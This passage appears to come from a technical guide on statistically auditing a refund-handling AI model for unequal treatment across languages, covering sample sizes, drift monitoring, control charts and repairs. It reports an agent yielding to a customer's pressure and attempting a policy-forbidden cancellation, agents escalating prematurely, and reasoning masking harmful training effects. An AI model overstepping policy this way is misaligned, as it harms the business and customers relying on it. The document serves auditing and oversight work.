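n = ([z₁ √(a + b) + z₂ √(a + b − (a − b)²)] / (a − b))²

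where z₁ is 1.96 for a test at the 5% level and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, meaning that the test would detect the gap in four audits out of five. The calculation is

n = ([1.96 × √0.07 + 0.84 × √0.0691] / 0.03)² ≈ 609

so the auditor needs about 610 different matched cases. Repeating or rewording a case doesn't count as adding one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* likewise treats all the paraphrases of one question as a single unit in its statistics.

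Testing three languages against English gives chance three opportunities to produce a false alarm. If the tests were independent, an assistant with no gaps would fail at least one of them 14% of the time. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which raises the number of cases:

| Comparisons | Level for each test | Cases if 7% flip | Cases if 13% flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil with English | 5% | 609 | 1,132 |
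| Three languages with English | 1.67% | 812 | 1,510 |
| All six pairs of the four languages | 0.83% | 939 | 1,747 |

In the last column, the gap is still 3 points, but 8% of cases are assumed to favour English and 5% to favour Tamil, as might happen with a noisier assistant. The extra flips cancel out in the gap but make it harder to detect. Detecting a gap of 1.5 points instead of 3, with 7% flips and a single comparison, takes even more cases, about 2,440.

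Every language uses the same cases, so testing three languages against English takes 812 cases, each in four versions. With three runs of each version, the total is 9,744 conversations, plus the positive controls. Holm's procedure, which Yao, Yang and colleagues used, is slightly less strict than dividing the 5% threshold by three for every test. The smallest of the three p-values must be below 1.67%, the next below 2.5% and the largest below 5%, and testing stops at the first failure. Fagerland and colleagues found that the mid-p version of McNemar's test needs at most three more pairs than the simple formula gives.

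An audit of this size can also support a finding that approval rates are equivalent. If the true approval rates in English and Tamil are equal but 7% of decisions flip between the languages, a test with 812 cases would show the rates to be equivalent within 3 percentage points about 89% of the time. This calculation uses the 90% interval described earlier for a single language.

### Retesting after each change

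An assistant that passes an audit can later start to decide differently. The shop may change its prompt, policy or translation software, and a model provider may update a model without changing its name. In a small trial in *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), database code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a security test the next.

An update can improve an assistant's average performance and still harm particular customers. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found this on six benchmarks, and found no single signal, such as the new model's confidence, that reliably predicted which answers would get worse. The shop therefore has to rerun its cases after each update.

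*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, proposes a simple measure of drift between version t of a system and the next:

D = P(gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x))

Here g(x) is the type of outcome a version chooses for request x, such as answering or escalating. D is the flip rate between versions rather than between languages. D doesn't detect a drop in a refund from $54 to $20 if both count as granted, so the shop has to compare amounts too. *RADE* recommends using fresh cases alongside the fixed set. Fresh cases matter because developers may gradually adjust an assistant to a set they see repeatedly.

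The shop should calculate D for each language, along with the change in each group gap. If a new model changes 2% of English decisions and 9% of Tamil ones, an average over four languages could look harmless. *A Calibrated Instrument* reports a similar problem in its pilot test of seven kinds of behaviour, where two clearly shifted while the overall score stayed still.

A model's reasoning can also hide a change in its behavior. In the same paper, Jerry Kaplan trained a small Qwen model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers barely changed until 90% of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same model's answers worsened steadily as the harmful share grew. Kaplan tested for selfishness and compliance with harmful requests, not refund decisions, but a shop that shortens its assistant's reasoning to save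 money should still rerun the audit.

Old test results are a weak baseline because the old version may have changed since the shop tested it. If the provider still offers the old version, the shop should test it and the new version on the same day, in mixed order.

Some decisions should change after an update. If the shop cuts its return period from 30 days to 14, the assistant should switch from approving day-20 returns to refusing them in all four languages. These cases act as positive controls for the update. If Korean speakers still get refunds on day 20 and English speakers don't, the new rule hasn't taken effect equally in both languages.

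Going back to the old model can introduce new errors. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models that judge whether a document answers a search query. With one prompt, moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the judgements that Llama 3 got right, but moving back lost 21.8% of those that Llama 3.1 got right.

### Catching changes nobody announced

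The shop also needs regular checks for changes it doesn't know about. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a cheap check that repeatedly requests a single token from a model and compares the average probabilities of the possible tokens over time. This can detect a change as small as one step of further training, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. It works only if the provider reveals these probabilities, and it can't show whether any refund decision changed. The shop could run it daily to decide when to run the full set of cases.

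A control chart helps the shop tell a real change from ordinary noise. Suppose the shop reruns 800 cases in each language every week and counts how many decisions differ from the original ones. If 2% of English decisions and 4% of Tamil decisions normally change on a rerun, it should expect about 16 changes in English and 32 in Tamil. A common rule is to raise an alarm at three standard deviations above the expected count, or 28 changes in English and 49 in Tamil. Using the English limit for both languages would cause false alarms in Tamil in about four weeks out of five, while using the Tamil limit for both could let the rate of changed English decisions almost triple without an alarm.

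*Statistical process control via p-values* (2026) explains that the limit determines both the false-alarm rate and how long an unchanged process runs, on average, before its first false alarm. If each language's chart has a 1% chance of a false alarm every week, four independent charts will together produce one about every 25 weeks. The shop can widen the limits to get fewer false alarms, but it will then notice real changes later.

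A chart that looks at each week separately is slow to detect small, lasting changes. A cumulative sum chart (CUSUM), which *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) describes among other methods for deployed AI, adds up the excess from week to week:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ − k)

where xₜ is this week's count, μ the expected count and k a small allowance for noise. The alarm sounds when S exceeds a limit h. Suppose an update raises the weekly count of changed Tamil decisions from 32 to 40. With k = 3 and h = 25, the sum grows by about 5 a week and sets off the alarm in about six weeks. The limit of 49 would take about twelve weeks on average. Both charts would seldom raise a false alarm at these settings.

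These charts count changed decisions, so the shop needs a separate check for the group gap. If it ran McNemar's test on fresh cases every week at the 5% level, an assistant with no gap would have a 93% chance of failing at least once in a year. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023) describes a test that keeps the chance of any false alarm below a set level, however often the auditor checks the results.

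With matched cases, the auditor starts with one imaginary dollar and bets 30% of the current total that each flip will favour English. A correct guess multiplies the total by 1.3 and a wrong one by 0.7. If flips are equally likely in both directions, the total doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. If flips favour English by five to two, the total will typically reach $20 after about 35 flips, or around 500 cases at a flip rate of 7%. The auditor can stop as soon as the total reaches $20.

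### Comparing real customers

The paper's test works even when decisions about the two groups arrive at different times, so it also suits live requests. But even if a valid test finds a gap between two groups of customers, language may not be the cause, since the groups may ask for different things. Suppose the assistant approves 90% of simple requests and 40% of difficult ones in both languages. If 80% of English requests and 40% of Tamil requests are simple, it will approve 80% of requests in English and 60% in Tamil, even though it treats both languages the same.

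Adjusting for case mix means comparing like with like and then averaging:

adjusted gap = Σᵢ wᵢ (eᵢ − tᵢ)

where eᵢ and tᵢ are the approval rates in English and Tamil for requests of type i, and wᵢ is the share of that type in a common mix. In the example, both differences are zero, so the adjusted gap is zero.

The types should come from facts that existed before the conversation began, such as the product, its price and the days since delivery. The assistant can influence the number of turns, the recorded reason for the request and the evidence in the transcript. If it asks vaguer questions in Tamil and so collects less evidence, adjusting for that evidence would remove the difference the shop is looking for.

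A gap in live traffic is a reason to run matched cases, but it doesn't prove unequal treatment, because adjustment can't account for facts nobody recorded. Comparing live traffic also takes more data than running matched cases. To detect a difference between approval rates of 80% and 77%, the shop needs about 2,940 customers in each language, even if the mix of requests is identical.

A reversal on appeal means that a person disagreed with the assistant, but the number of reversals also depends on who appeals. Suppose the assistant wrongly refuses 50 English speakers and 100 Tamil speakers. If 40% of these English speakers appeal but only 15% of the Tamil speakers do, and staff correct every mistake, there will be 20 reversals in English and 15 in Tamil. The assistant will appear slightly more accurate in Tamil, even though it made twice as many mistakes in that language.

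An employee who can't read Tamil may rely on the assistant's English summary and repeat any misunderstanding in it. Appeals also can't show whether the assistant is too generous in one language, because customers have no reason to appeal a refund they shouldn't have received.

A random sample avoids the bias that arises because only some customers appeal. In each language, staff who read it decide perhaps 200 grants and 200 refusals again without seeing the assistant's decisions. If they find that 10% of the refusals were wrong, the margin of error is about 4 points, so a sample of this size can detect only large differences. The shop should draw the sample from everyone who contacted the assistant, and take a separate sample of customers who got no decision.

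### When old decisions guide new ones

Some assistants look up similar past cases before deciding a new one. Replacing the model may then not remove an old disparity, because the old model's decisions are still in the shop's records. The study by Yao, Yang and colleagues shows how strongly these records can influence a model.

In one of the researchers' test requests, a customer wants a refund from Steam, an online games shop. The customer bought a game nine days ago and has played it for three hours, and an update has since removed the online mode that the shop advertised. Steam guarantees refunds only for games played for less than two hours and decides other requests at its discretion. When shown no past cases, DeepSeek approved the request in one of six attempts. When shown three similar cases marked as denied, it approved none. When the researchers changed only those three decisions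 to approvals, it approved all six.

Across the 65 borderline requests, changing the decisions recorded in past cases from denials to approvals raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 41.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 31.3 to 52.0) and GPT-5.6 Luna's by 32.7. The past cases in these tests were near-copies of the new request. In a later run with DeepSeek, the effect was 43 points for near-copies of the new request but only 9 points for near-copies of another request under the same policy. The effect was also small, at 4 points, for requests outside the borderline selection.

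The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. With the recorded decisions removed, DeepSeek approved requests 26.2 points less often next to cases that deserved approval than next to cases that deserved denial. One possible reason is that three hours of play looks worse when the customers in the past cases played for under two. As a result, even correct records made the model stricter. It approved 55.1% of requests without past cases, 44.1% next to correctly approved cases and 28.7% next to correctly denied ones.

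Suppose the shop's previous assistant often refused valid borderline requests in Tamil. If the search finds past cases with similar wording, a new Tamil request will mostly bring up old Tamil cases, including the wrongful refusals. The new model may then refuse the request too, even if it understands Tamil perfectly, and later searches can retrieve that refusal as another past case.

A disparity could also arise without any old mistakes. English speakers have probably left more records, so their requests are more likely to closely match an earlier one. If those matching records make the model stricter, as they did in the study, English speakers could do worse. Both of these examples are guesses, because the study didn't vary the language and nobody seems to have tested this effect across languages.

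Deciding old cases again before showing them to the model helps, but not reliably. When a quarter of the stored decisions were wrong at random, they shifted DeepSeek's new decisions by 15.7 points toward the errors. Having a model decide the old cases again cut this shift by an estimated 31–50%, less than the 70% the researchers had aimed for, partly because the model made new errors. If it makes more errors in Tamil, the Tamil records will stay less reliable.

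An auditor can measure how much past cases influence the assistant's decisions by running the matched cases with the past cases, without them, and with their recorded decisions reversed. The auditor must keep the test decisions out of the store of past cases. Otherwise the assistant could find the English version of a case while deciding the Tamil one, which could make the two decisions more alike and hide a disparity that real customers would face.

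### Choosing a repair

The right repair depends on where the audit finds the problem:

| Repair | What it can fix | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up names in both orders | Failed identity checks | Misread requests |
| A fixed list of questions to ask | Facts missing from the conversation | Misread answers |
| Policy rules in code | Forbidden refunds, wrong payment methods | Refunds the assistant never proposes |
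| A check before escalation | Cases the assistant gives up on too early | Wrong decisions it makes itself |
| A separate threshold for each language | Unequal error rates | Unequal waits |
| Rewriting requests in one style | Some group gaps | Most flips |
| A majority vote over several runs | Occasional mistakes | Mistakes the assistant usually makes |
| Training for consistency | Disagreement between languages | Errors that all languages share |

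*LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi et al., 2026) adds policy rules in code to agents on a later version of τ-bench. The software stores every record the agent has looked up and checks each proposed change against those records. The shop has 12 such rules. For example, the order must belong to the customer, and the item must have been delivered.

In an airline test, a customer named Amelia Rossi demands a refund for a basic economy ticket and says that "no" isn't an acceptable answer. The agent gives in and tries to cancel the booking. The code blocks the cancellation because the customer booked more than 24 hours ago, has no insurance and isn't on a cancelled flight. The code reads only the booking records, so it would have blocked the same attempt if the conversation had been in Tamil.

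With these rules and the organised records, three models succeeded on 6 to 25 percentage points more of the shop tasks, but their single-attempt success on the phone company's tasks fell by 4 to 14 points. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) also enforces rules outside the model on these benchmarks, and reports that agents that tried to break the policy still completed their tasks about as often as before. Neither paper compares languages.

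This kind of code can stop a refund but can't make the assistant issue one. In the failures that remained with *LedgerAgent*, 70% of errors were required actions the agent never took. In the shop, the agent often handed a customer to staff after a payment problem, although the policy allowed another solution. If the assistant wrongly refuses refunds to Tamil speakers, the code has nothing to check. It also can't help when the decisive fact is in the customer's message, such as whether a lamp arrived broken.

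*Think Before You Act* (2026) deals with premature escalation. Before an agent hands over a case, a decision model checks whether the agent has tried every required step, and sends it back if it hasn't. Together with a check on proposed changes, this raised the share of phone-company tasks solved in all three runs by an average of 16.9 percentage points across eight agents. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share rose from 39.5% to 80.7%. Results were mixed on airline tasks, where the researchers turned off the escalation check because it flagged 26% of handovers in conversations that had otherwise succeeded.

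The check may work less well in some languages because the decision model has to understand the conversation. That model is based on Qwen3.8, and in the tests of confidence thresholds, models built on Qwen3.8 lost the most accuracy in Tamil. A shop that added the check could therefore rescue more English cases than Tamil ones and widen the gap.

Running the assistant several times and taking the majority decision can narrow or widen the gap between languages. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025) found that models' answers to knowledge questions vary more outside English, and that combining several answers reduces the gap. If an assistant grants a valid refund 95% of the time in English and 80% in Tamil, a majority of five runs raises these rates to 99.9% and 94.2%, narrowing the gap from 15 points to about 6. But if it grants a borderline request 55% of the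 time in English and 45% in Tamil, the same method gives 59.3% and 40.7%, widening the gap from 10 points to about 19.

Researchers have also trained models to answer more consistently across languages. *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports significant improvements across 26 languages. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* found that such training worked better than the average result of adding examples, describing a persona in the prompt or adjusting the model's internal activity. However, *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (Manev, 2026), which tested factual questions in three languages, concludes that simple instructions may transfer better than training. None of these studies involves refunds, and a shop that rents a commercial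 model may not be able to retrain it. A more consistent model can also give the same wrong answer in every language, so the auditor still needs to know which customers the policy entitles to a refund.

If the records contain all the relevant facts, the shop can go further than *LedgerAgent* and have code both approve and refuse requests. If a customer returns an unopened item on day 10 and the policy allows 30 days, the language model only has to work out which item the customer means. The code then approves the refund and calculates the amount. The assistant can still pick the wrong item when the customer writes in Tamil, but the code applies the same return period in every language.
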